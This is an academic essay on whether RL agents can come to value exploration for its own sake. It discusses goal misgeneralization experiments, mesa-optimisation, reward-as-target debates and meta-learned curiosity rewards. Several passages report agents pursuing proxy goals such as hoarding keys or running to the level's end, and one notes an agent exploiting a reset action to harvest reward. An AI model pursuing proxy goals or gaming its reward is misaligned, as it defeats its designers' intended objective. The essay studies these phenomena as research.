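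The researchers trained their agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, by default on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With 3 keys and 6 chests, for example, every key opens a chest, so collecting a key is always useful. But with 6 keys and 3 chests, the last three keys are useless.

In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, leaving chests unopened. The behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training may have produced this goal because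 keys in the training mazes were correlated with reward and were easier to get than opened chests.

The detours brought no benefit and slightly reduced the agents' discounted reward. The researchers set γ at 0.999, so a detour of 100 steps before the last chest reduces the discounted reward for that chest by about 10 percent. Forgetfulness can't explain the hoarding either, because although the agents had no memory, the screen always showed the keys they were holding.

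*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the same game to explain why training can fail to prevent this. It compares the true goal, which rewards only opened chests, with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour, because an agent with the proxy goal picks up keys a little earlier than it should but still opens chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the proxy goal leads to long detours. An agent trained only where keys are scarce therefore gets almost as much reward with the proxy goal as with the true goal, so training does little to favour one over the other.

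Exploration could become an end in the same way. Searching is useful only while there is something useful to find, just as collecting keys is useful only while there are chests left to open. If searching always led to reward in training, the agent had no chance to learn when to stop.

Learned exploration also differs from key collecting in important ways. Keys all look alike, so a network can learn to head for them just by recognising them. An agent that sought out the unknown would have to recognise what it had not yet seen, which would normally require a memory. The training differed too. The key collectors never came across a useless key, but the key agent's later trials took place in a room it had already searched, where searching again instead of walking straight to the desk meant getting the key later. Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning therefore includes many occasions when exploring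 wastes time.

A little of this kind of experience made a large difference in another game, CoinRun, where agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if it was placed randomly in 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. If exploration is similar, training agents in a few rooms where looking around is pointless might be enough to keep exploration a means rather than an end.

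### Goals that arise in training

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered a more radical possibility, mesa-optimisation. As Langosco and colleagues explain it, this happens when a model learns its own optimisation process, even if nobody trained it to do so. The model then searches for whatever best achieves an inner objective, which may differ from the outer objective its designers specified. The key agent's outer objective is to get keys. Its inner objective could be the same, or it could be to examine everything in the room.

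An outer loop that rewards only keys might produce the second objective because that objective is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured whatever increased the number of people's descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. These goals are simpler, and people can make progress on them every day. They also cite a 2010 observation by Satinder Singh and colleagues that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when it trains on a proxy. New sights could be such a proxy for the key agent, because it sees something new in every drawer but finds the key only once.

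Researchers would have good reason to say that the key agent explored for its own sake if they found that its network compared possible actions by how much each would reveal, even when no key was at stake. The key collectors provide no such evidence. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that agents can end up with the wrong goal without it. Their agents may only have a strong tendency to approach keys.

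Another argument, which appears in online discussions of AI, starts from human psychology. People seem to value play, mastery and learning at least as much as external rewards, so advanced AI systems may also come to value internal rewards above external ones. However, these human drives are supposed to be innate, and their equivalent in an artificial agent is a novelty bonus or some other built-in reward. A system might well give more weight to a built-in reward than to its task reward, as the novelty agent does when β is high, but that does not show that a desire for keys can turn into a desire to explore for its own sake.

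### Habit, error and fading

Persistence alone does not show that a means has become an end. Mill allowed that people can keep doing something out of habit when they no longer want it for itself.

Arpaly and Schroeder use habit and mistaken expectations to explain why addicts keep taking drugs. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that real habits, such as tics, are rather easy to overcome once a person notices them, whereas noticing an addiction does not weaken it. Allport similarly held that a motive differs from a reflex because it overcomes obstacles and restrains conflicting impulses. The key collectors have some of this flexibility, since they found their way to keys through mazes they had never seen, which a fixed sequence of movements could not explain.

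Langosco and colleagues propose measuring the difference by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it was pursuing some goal or if it was following a fixed rule for reacting to what was in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and a probability of 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. The method also cannot distinguish a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake from one it pursues, perhaps mistakenly, as a means.

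Their work on CoinRun raises a further doubt about stored values. The agents had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated values during training. After training, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had usually been. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent left that spot and walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The key collectors had the same two-part design, so they may have persisted because of a learned habit of acting, regardless of the values the critic had stored.

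A stored value also fades if the agent keeps learning. Suppose the agent that values opening a drawer at 0.20 already has the key, gets −0.05 each time it opens another drawer, and expects nothing further. After n useless drawers, its estimate is

−0.05 + 0.25 × (1 − α)ⁿ

where α is the learning rate. The agent stops when the estimate falls below zero.

| Learning rate (α) | Useless drawers opened before the agent stops |
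|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0 (fixed weights) | It never stops |

Allport's sailor is different because his craving for the sea has lasted for years without helping him earn a living, and may even have grown. If so, the sea has become rewarding in itself, and he is not simply acting on an old estimate that experience has yet to correct.

An agent that is still learning can also keep valuing exploration, as long as exploring keeps leading to reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares learning to a demon that edits an agent's desires whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected. The demon makes no edits when the agent predicts its rewards correctly, so the first desire that predicts them well tends to stay. For example, a child who has learned that eating candy is rewarding does not start to want certain brain signals after learning that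 they predict the same reward. Similarly, an agent might learn early on that unfamiliar places lead to reward, and only later that keys are the reason. As long as unfamiliar places kept leading to keys, there would be no prediction error to shift the value from the places to the keys.

Defenders of the view can also reply that engineers often freeze an agent's weights after training, as in the last row of the table. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about hypothetical AI systems that learn as the brain does, considers switching off the process that updates desires. The agent's desires come to fit its reward function more and more closely while the process runs, but if it is switched off, they depend on what the agent happened to experience beforehand. A taste for exploring could survive in such an agent because no further updates would correct it.

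The reply is weaker for the key agent, which also learns in memory. Wang and colleagues' bandit networks kept adjusting their choices in response to rewards after their weights were frozen. The key agent could presumably do the same with searching. If it had trained in rooms where searching sometimes stopped leading to reward, a few empty drawers might be enough to make it stop searching for the rest of the episode, even though its weights had not changed. If searching had always led to reward in training, the network might have no way of learning from the empty drawers.

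The program clears the agent's memory before the next episode, so the agent starts searching again just as readily, however often searching failed in the last room. An agent that cared only about keys would do the same, since the next room is new and the key could be anywhere, so this persistence alone doesn't show that the agent explores for its own sake. The agent's fixed weights support that view only if it goes on searching within an episode after it has learned that there is nothing useful left to find.

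## The view that neither kind of agent fits the contrast

Both views discussed so far assume that the agents want things, but they disagree about whether the key agent wants to explore as a means or as an end. There are four independent arguments for doubting that the contrast applies to such agents at all, and only one of them is about curiosity.

### What reward does to a network

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from what reward does during training. He concentrates on policy-gradient learning. In a simple version, the network gives each action a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and learns from each attempt by this rule:

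change in the score of the chosen action = α × reward × (1 − its probability)

Suppose an agent at the door of the furnished room is equally likely to search or wait, and α is 0.4. If it searches and gets a reward of 1, the score for searching rises by 0.2 and the score for waiting falls by 0.2, which raises the probability of searching from 0.5 to about 0.6. If the reward is 0, the scores stay the same. The reward determines how much the network changes, but the network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input.

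Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was already having some. Similarly, if someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious motive to press it, because it has never done anything to get the button pressed.

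One of Turner's two conclusions is that agents trained this way will probably not come to value the reward signal above all else. This is compatible with the contrast between means and ends, since the novelty agent could want new sights and the key agent could want keys without either caring about the reward signal.

He also argues that a reward function does not describe what the trained agent values, contrary to Sripada's view that it fixes the agent's ends. This is a greater threat to the contrast. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training reinforces reaching red objects just as strongly as getting reward. Similarly, if an agent had a novelty bonus and usually saw new things after passing through a doorway, training would also reinforce passing through doorways. So adding a novelty bonus does not by itself give the agent a basic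 appetite for novelty. Both agents are policies shaped by past reward, and we would have to examine each policy to find out what, if anything, it pursues.

This conflicts with the reward theory of desire, according to which desires are found in whatever drives learning. Turner treats weight updates as something that happens to an agent, while Schroeder treats reward learning as part of the creature that has the desires. The learning system is plainly part of the creature in animals, but in artificial agents it is often a separate program that engineers can remove after training.

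The best reply concerns agents like the key agent. In an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one answer compares two networks trained to choose between two arms, where the left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. The first network has no memory and receives no input. It learns to choose left, and if training stops and the arms are then swapped, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. The second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and has trained on arms that sometimes swap. After a swap, it chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times without reward and then switches to the other, even though its weights are frozen. The answer concludes that an outer algorithm with no concept of reward has produced an inner one that pursues reward.

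In a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin makes a related distinction. A simple network in training never processes the reward for its latest action, but a transformer that receives its past rewards as input can connect them with what it saw and did, and choose differently as a result.

Oddly, this reply makes the key agent, whose designers never rewarded exploring, a better candidate for pursuing reward than an ordinary novelty agent, which never receives its bonus as an input. (Never Give Up, which does receive its latest bonus, is an exception.) If the key agent does pursue reward, its searching looks like a means again.

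However, an agent can use reward to choose without wanting it. According to the answer that describes the two networks, a one-line program could replace the second one, repeating the last choice if the sum of recent rewards is high enough and otherwise switching. It would be strange to say that this program wants reward. The network, too, may treat reward just as a sign of which arm to choose.

In 2022 Turner doubted that an agent early in its training would have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. By 2025 he accepted that reinforcement learning could strengthen such thoughts in a language model, because the model has already been trained on text about reward. Whether this happens has to be tested, and the answer may differ between a language model that learns to explore and an agent that starts from random weights.

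### The puzzle of reward

In an online post, *Two notions of a goal*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx distinguishes the states an agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, from the measure by which it judges how good those states are. He agrees with Turner that agents typically do not pursue reward as such, but thinks reward must still serve as the measure. An agent that keeps learning needs a common scale to weigh what it now pursues against the chance of discovering something better.

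This argument is stronger for people than for the key agent, which may explore at the right times out of trained habit, without comparing the two options.

In his 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx asks what the reward function corresponds to in people and other animals. He thinks reward has to be simple enough for an inborn signal to carry, so that the creature can learn from it, but also has to be what the creature is ultimately trying to achieve. He calls the conflict between these two demands the puzzle of reward.

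One solution identifies reward with inborn responses to things like rich food, sex and bodily harm. People can learn from these signals. But if the signals are also what people ultimately seek, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. Most people regard such behaviour as a malfunction and can resist it when they think about it.

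Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, offer a different solution, in which goals define reward. They point out that the taste of an apple is one more thing an animal senses, so the animal itself has to work out what it is worth. They propose that it does this by comparing its present state with a desired state, called a setpoint, rather as a thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the one on the dial:

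reward = distance from the setpoint before acting − distance afterwards

Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its straight-line distance from its setpoint is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces this to 2.24, for a reward of 0.93. A unit of food reduces it only to 3, for a reward of 0.16, so the animal drinks. Once it has drunk enough, water brings no reward.

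Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire new setpoints as they learn, such as for financial security or moral worth. This would explain why people work so hard to finish a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing seems to be the only reward. It would also explain what it takes for exploring to become an end. If the key agent acquired a setpoint of having seen the whole room, seeing each new corner would be rewarding because it brought the agent closer to that state, whether or not there was a key to find.

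De Font-Reaulx objects that this view cannot explain where the goals come from. People presumably acquire new goals by learning, but learning needs something to aim at, which the goals were supposed to provide. He also doubts that proving a famous mathematical conjecture and eating calories could play the same role in a mind. Defenders of the view could answer the first objection by starting with inborn setpoints, such as those for food and water. They would then have to explain how a setpoint for moral worth develops from these and becomes more than a means of getting food.

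### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own solution, evidentialism, assigns the two jobs to different things. The mind learns from reward signals about a further quantity, which he calls basic value. It tries to estimate basic value and to get as much of it as it can.

He compares this with seeing how far away something is. Light from the object produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to represent depth. The representation is about the distance to the object, although the brain received only the signal. Similarly, a bite of food produces a reward signal, which the brain uses to estimate how good the food is.

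The analogy explains why people might refuse to press the button. An artificial reward signal is like an optical illusion, which a person can discount after learning how it works. The analogy also explains how reading can change what people want. Someone who reads that a donut contains 600 calories may want it less, without tasting it. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an online essay, proposes a similar view, using the example of a person who tries escamoles (edible ant larvae), enjoys them, and takes the enjoyment as evidence that they are good.

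In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each step, written u_θ(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent does not know θ. After each step it receives an observation, which is more likely under some values of θ than others, and it updates its beliefs b(θ) by Bayes' rule. Its estimate of how good a state is averages over the possibilities:

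estimated value of s = sum over θ of b(θ) × V_θ(s)

V_θ(s) is the value that s would have, given the best policy, if θ were the true parameter.

For example, suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a new sight has a basic value of 1 or of 0. A pleasant signal follows a new sight 80 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second. After one such signal, the agent's estimate of the basic value rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and after two it rises to 0.88. If the agent then discovers that a faulty sensor produced both signals, the estimate should return to 0.5.

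An agent can learn this way without Bayes' rule by replacing the reward in the temporal-difference equation with the observation. De Font-Reaulx points out that under standard assumptions its estimates will still converge on the right values if the signal is correct on average. If the signal is not, they may never do so. For example, if healthy eating has basic value for an agent but its signal responds to sugar, the agent will keep overrating cake.

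From this he concludes that "nothing has terminal or instrumental value full stop". On this view, every motivation has the same aim, to track expected basic value. It would be a mistake to ask whether the key agent wants to explore for its own sake, because neither exploring nor keys nor anything else is a final end. Everything has an estimated value, which new evidence could change.

Under the model, an agent also has a reason to explore that neither agent in the furnished room has. By trying things, it could learn whether keys are worth having as well as where they are. In an online comment signed paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx adds that an agent unsure whether its reward signal was accurate would have reason to avoid irreversible actions, in case it was wrong about what was valuable.

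Defenders of the contrast can reply that the model still contains it. Grinding coffee beans may have no basic value but a high expected value, because drinking the coffee has basic value. The agent may be unsure which of its activities have basic value and which only lead to it, but the formula for u_θ assumes a difference. New sights are worth having only as a means unless θ gives them a basic value above zero.

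De Font-Reaulx could answer that even drinking the coffee is not an end, since the mind wants only basic value and the coffee is just one place to find it. Drinking it would then be like the act of tolerance in the earlier example of the drunk outside the window, an instance of what the person wants rather than a means to it. On this answer, drinking coffee is no longer a final end, but grinding the beans is still a means, because it is not an instance of basic value. The distinction between searching for a key and having it therefore remains in much the same place.

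It is also unclear what would make an agent's estimates of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says that we can explain everything Kurt does even if holiness does not exist. He defines basic value by the part it plays in regulating motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. That definition may be enough to explain behaviour, but we cannot tell from it whether the true θ gives value to new sights, or whether an agent that nobody designed this way has a true θ at all.

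Evidentialism is a theory of natural agents. De Font-Reaulx describes ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the same number serves both to train the agent and to measure its success. Ordinary novelty agents and key agents belong to this special case, at least as their designers describe them. To build an agent that fits the full theory, a designer would have to give it a target that its reward signal could measure incorrectly.

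### Radioman and the conditions for desire

Both the reward theory and the simplest action theory imply that desires are fairly easy to have. Quinn's case of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across, suggests that they are harder to have. Radioman's urge combines with his beliefs to make him act, but it is unconnected to anything else he cares about and seems to give him no reason to turn on radios.

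Butlin uses this case to argue that many AI systems pursue goals without having desires. His 2024 paper, *The agency in language agents*, is about language models that run inside a program with a memory and the means to act. In the best-known example, by Park and colleagues (2023), 25 such agents live in a simulated small town. One, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited other characters and collected suggestions. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on the debate, Butlin accepts that these are real agents. He thinks they are a step closer to having desires than ordinary reinforcement learners, because they represent their goals explicitly, but he sets two further conditions.

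The first is that the agent must use its goals in practical reasoning. The process that selects its actions must be able to succeed or fail at finding actions that serve its goals. A language model's original function was to predict the next word. If it describes a sensible next step towards a party because people in its training data would do so, it may be succeeding only at prediction. It is an open question whether training also gives such models the function of choosing actions that serve a goal.

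The second condition is that the agent must acquire and revise its desires in a way that tends to make them fit together. Several processes do this in people. The same reward signals underlie many desires, frustration leads people to give up conflicting desires, interests grow or fade with experience, and people endorse some desires on reflection and suppress others. The characters in the simulated town do not meet this condition. Their designers wrote their goals, and although the characters reflect on their memories, they do not reflect on whether to keep those goals.

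The two agents in the furnished room do better on the first condition than on the second. Reinforcement learning selected their ways of choosing actions for how much reward they brought over many steps, so these can succeed or fail in a clear sense. The language models that Jiang and colleagues trained to explore across several attempts may meet the first condition for the same reason.

On the second condition, the novelty agent's two goals share a reward signal, since its learning rule adds the bonus to the task reward, and the agent is drawn less to any particular place as it becomes familiar during training. But the agent has no way to notice that its goals conflict and give one of them up. In the room where taking the coin ended the episode, an agent with a large bonus avoided the coin. The key agent has only one goal, so it has no conflicting goals to make coherent, unless searching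 has become a second goal. A taste for searching that persisted whatever happened to the agent's other goals would closely resemble Radioman's urge.

Butlin's earlier paper *Why Hunger is not a Desire* distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, partly because experiments suggest that they influence action in different ways. This is another reason to be cautious about the novelty agent. If a bonus works as hunger does, the agent might have a drive towards novelty without a desire for it. It could still have a basic appetite in the loose sense, but we could not call that appetite a final desire.

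The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini disagree with Butlin. As *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains, they argue that most leading theories of mind already imply that language agents probably have beliefs and desires, so anyone who adds a condition has to justify it independently. In response to cases like Radioman's, they say that a bare disposition to act is not the kind of desire that matters morally. A language agent's goals, unlike Radioman's urge, are part of its reasoning about how to achieve larger aims. Butlin's conditions may also describe what is typical of human desire rather than what is necessary for it, since a person with two passions that never stopped conflicting would still have both.

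Even if Butlin is right, something like the contrast remains. Suppose Radioman goes to a shop for batteries because his radio has none. He goes as a means to turning on the radio, and would stay at home if he had batteries. We can deny that he desires to turn on the radio and still say that he goes to the shop in order to turn it on. Likewise, we could ask whether the key agent's searching depends on its pursuit of keys without deciding whether it desires either. But we could no longer call what we found a final or an instrumental desire.

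### Curiosity without a sharp line

The fourth argument comes from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks many animals are curious. Nagel quotes his view that curiosity differs only in degree from inquiry that serves a practical purpose. In both, the creature registers that it does not know something and judges whether that matters. In curiosity it judges by its lasting interests and values, and in practical inquiry by its current goals. For example, a woman walking in a park notices something moving in a tree. She likes nature programmes and cares about wildlife, so she becomes curious and goes closer, while someone without these interests might walk on.

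If Carruthers is right, how long an agent has had a concern matters more than whether it explores as a means. AdA received a new goal with each task, so its experiments would be practical inquiry. The key agent has pursued keys in every room it has been in. Its interest in them is as lasting as any it has, so its searching might count as curiosity about where keys are.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, which develops a newer theory of his, makes the contrast even less clear by describing curiosity as a state that directly makes investigating attractive. An animal that fails to recognise something feels an urge to approach, sniff or look at it. The animal needs no concept of knowledge and no question in mind, just as a hungry animal may feel an urge to eat what is in front of it. Some of these urges are inborn, and experience raises or lowers their value. The animal learns others because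 acting on them has led to reward, as children learn to ask questions aloud. The key agent's habit of opening drawers could have the same form as one of these learned urges.

But the newer theory also offers a way to distinguish the two agents. It holds that a curious creature finds learning itself rewarding, and that this reward strengthens new ways of investigating. The novelty agent's bonus plays roughly this role, at least if the bonus tracks learning. The key agent has no such reward unless training has produced one inside its network. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers also distinguishes desires that involve feeling from the goal states that many philosophers confuse with them, so he does not treat everything that motivates a creature as the same kind of state.

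Nagel objects that curiosity often has nothing to do with a creature's other interests. In an experiment by Hsee and Ruan (2016), people who thought they were waiting for a study to begin sat for four minutes with a box of trick pens. Ten pens had red stickers and always gave a painful shock when clicked, ten had green stickers and never did, and ten had yellow stickers and might or might not. On average, people clicked 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red. Nagel asks whether a person who clicks the yellow pens is supposed to have a lasting interest in pens.

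She raises the same question about monkeys that work at a mechanical puzzle with six catches until they can open it reliably, although they can see from the start that it contains no food. Octopuses explore plastic toys just as often when they have eaten as when they are hungry. Nagel suggests that this independence from other goals may make curiosity a motive of its own. She thinks the creature is attracted by a gap in its knowledge that it could easily close. That would also explain the woman in the park, who half recognises what she sees because she is interested in wildlife.

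Carruthers could answer that people and animals have a lasting interest in learning as such, which would account for the pens, the puzzle and the toys. But defenders of the contrast mean the same thing by wanting to find things out for its own sake, so this answer would restore the distinction they draw. If he instead requires a more specific interest, the yellow pens remain hard to explain.

### Undoing the contrast or moving it

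Of these arguments, only evidentialism would rule out the contrast for people as well as machines, and only if we take literally its claim that nothing has terminal or instrumental value. We have reason not to, because its own model distinguishes what has basic value from what leads to it. Under Butlin's conditions, the contrast still applies to people but would apply to neither kind of agent, since an agent with no desires has neither final nor instrumental ones. We could still ask which of the agent's activities depend on which others.

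If Turner is right, the contrast applies to the trained network rather than the reward function. This matters most for the novelty agent, since we can no longer assume that it explores for the sake of exploring just because its designers rewarded it for doing so. If Carruthers is right, the contrast is a matter of degree, and an agent's exploring could depend more or less on its other goals.

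## Does it matter where an appetite came from?

Suppose an engineer has a program search for the novelty agent's bonus instead of writing it. The program tries thousands of reward functions on agents in furnished rooms and keeps the one whose agents collect the most keys. The winning function might reward new sights. It would then exist because it helped agents collect keys, just as the key agent's habit of searching does. Yet the agent that learns from it could have the same code as a novelty agent whose bonus the engineer wrote by hand. If an appetite with an instrumental origin can never be final, these two identical agents would differ in what they want for its own sake.

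### Rewards chosen for their results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this kind of search a general form. It requires a learning agent, a set of reward functions the agent could learn from, a range of environments, and a measure of fitness that scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is

r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h)

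where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from the range, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The search is the outer loop and the agent's own learning is the inner loop. Fitness corresponds to task reward, but the agent learns only from r.

The candidate reward functions include one that simply rewards the agent whenever its fitness rises, so the optimal function can never do worse than that one. The optimal function can do better if the agent has a short life or limited ability to learn, which is why Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separate an agent's goals from its designer's.

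In one of the 2009 experiments, the agent lived on a small grid with boxes in two of the corners. Opening a box exposed the food inside for a single step, after which the food escaped. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness. The agent lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food in the first 10,000. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each box was closed, half-open or open. The best one was:

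| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 |

The agent could not eat in the first half of its life, so opening boxes was the only thing that changed its reward. It learned to find and open them, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent whose reward depended only on eating still had to learn, once food appeared, that boxes led to it. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

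This reward pays for opening boxes however familiar they are, so it is closer to a taste for play than to a novelty bonus. Something more like a novelty bonus emerged in a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. It could see a worm only when it reached it, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The candidate rewards had the form

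reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part therefore pays the bird for doing what it has not done lately.

| Reward function | a | b | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
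| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When rewarded only for food, the bird usually got stuck because its model of the world kept predicting worms where it had found them before. The best reward function gave unfamiliar actions nearly seven times as much weight as eating, although the search selected it only for the number of worms eaten.

### Searching for curiosity

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) replaced exhaustive search with a neural network that learns what to reward. In each lifetime, a new agent starts with random weights and learns only from the network's rewards. The network takes as input everything that has happened in that lifetime, including the task rewards. The outer loop adjusts the network so that agents collect more task reward over their whole lifetimes.

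In a task called Empty Rooms, each agent had 200 trials to find an invisible goal and keep returning to it. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going back there. Two hand-written bonuses, one based on counts and the other on prediction error, tended to keep the agent exploring after it found the goal.

In another task, three objects had values that stayed fixed for the agent's lifetime. A could be worth anything from −1 to 1, B was never worth more than 0, and C was worth between 0 and 0.5. The network rewarded the agent for trying A and C in the first few trials and then for returning to the better one, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. So its rewards did not encourage curiosity about everything unknown, since B's exact value was unknown too, but learning it could never help the agent.

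Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for bonuses in the form of short computer programs. Each program combined at most seven operations, including neural networks and stores of recent observations. Discarding duplicates and programs that could not work left about 52,000, and the researchers ran about half of them. The best one, which they call FAST, trains a network to guess the agent's action from the situation that followed it. It gives a bonus when the network's guess from the new situation differs greatly from its guess from the previous one. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were variants of FAST, which they believe nobody had proposed before.

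A second search looked for a way to combine the bonus, i, with the task reward, r. When the bonus is small, the best rule found is roughly

reward = i² + (1 − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r

where t is the agent's age and T is its lifespan. A new agent learns from the bonus alone and an old one almost entirely from task reward. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that curiosity evolved to encourage exploration early in life.

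They had found the programs in a single simulated room, which the agent saw as an image. To see how well the programs transferred, they tried the best 16 on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". The table gives confidence intervals for average reward.

| Bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Found by search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
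| Designed by researchers | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs did about as well as bonuses that people had designed. But the first search scored programs by how many different squares the agent visited, so its outer loop selected for exploration itself. Zheng and colleagues' reward network is a cleaner case of curiosity found for the sake of task reward, because its outer loop counted only task reward.

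In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) use reinforcement learning to train a system whose actions are the rewards it gives another agent. They tested it on simulated robot arms that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. New agents had only 4,000 steps to learn, and they succeeded more often with the learned rewards than with detailed rewards designed by people. The learned rewards also worked when the target was in a new position, but they were much less effective on kinds of task not included in the training. They may guide the arm toward success without rewarding novelty.

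More recent work has extended such searches to other fields. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) searches for programs that score how interesting a new mathematical object is. An agent receives the score as a reward, and the search favours programs that lead to more task reward in the long run. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to propose reward functions for mathematics problems and agent tasks, and its proposals improved during training. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task reward stays at full strength while evolution sets the weights of three other rewards, one of which is given for any action that visibly changes the world.

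### Basic for which loop?

The reward for new places in Empty Rooms exists only because it led to task reward, so it is derived with respect to the outer loop. But each learner had this reward from its first step, rather than first wanting the goal and then coming to want new places as a way of reaching it. The appetite is therefore basic for the learner. On the reward theory of desire it is also final, because it drives the learner's learning. Calling the appetite "basic" is thus incomplete without saying which loop is meant.

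People who disagree about the key agent can agree about this case. Sripada, for example, already counts whatever an agent's reward function specifies as an intrinsic aim, whether or not evolution had a use for it. The case gives only limited support to the view that a means can become an end. Unlike Mill's miser, the learner in Empty Rooms never went through such a change, because the instrumental part of the history came before it existed.

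One objection is that the learner is only part of the agent. The reward network stops rewarding visits to new places once the agent finds the goal, so the network and the learner together seem to be pursuing the goal. But an appetite can depend on circumstances and still be for something wanted for its own sake while it lasts. A child's hunger stops once the child is full, but the child may have wanted the food itself.

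A learner may also find an easier way to get a reward and keep using it, even when this defeats the reward's purpose in the outer loop. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of rewards found by search, recounts an earlier experiment in which an agent rewarded for satiation exploited a reset action to get the reward.

### When the outer loop delivers a policy

The same reasoning might seem to make the key agent's exploring basic. The agent already pursued keys and habitually searched when its weights were frozen, before anyone used it. If we count only what has happened since then, neither developed from the other.

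But this does not mean that the key agent values exploring for its own sake. In the earlier table of appetites, the cell for something basic yet wanted only as a means looked empty, unless inborn wiring could supply a means and an end together. An outer loop can do that. The key agent may have started out with weights that already made it pursue keys and search in order to find them.

In Empty Rooms, the appetite was both basic and final for the learner because the outer loop produced a reward signal. For the key agent, the outer loop produced a policy. If both agents came across a ladder for the first time and climbing it brought new sights, the agent with the reward signal would learn to climb ladders. Nothing in the key agent would strengthen climbing for that reason, unless training had produced an internal reward for new sights.

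Zheng and colleagues compared learned rewards with a learned policy by training an RL² network, the same kind of agent as the key agent, on their tasks. With the original controls, it did better than new agents that learned from the reward network, because it had already learned how to move around. They then swapped left with right and up with down. New agents still learned well from the learned rewards, but the RL² network did badly. When they added four diagonal moves, the learned rewards still worked, but the old policy could not be applied. The rewards also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reward function captures "what" an agent should strive for, while a policy captures "how" it should behave.

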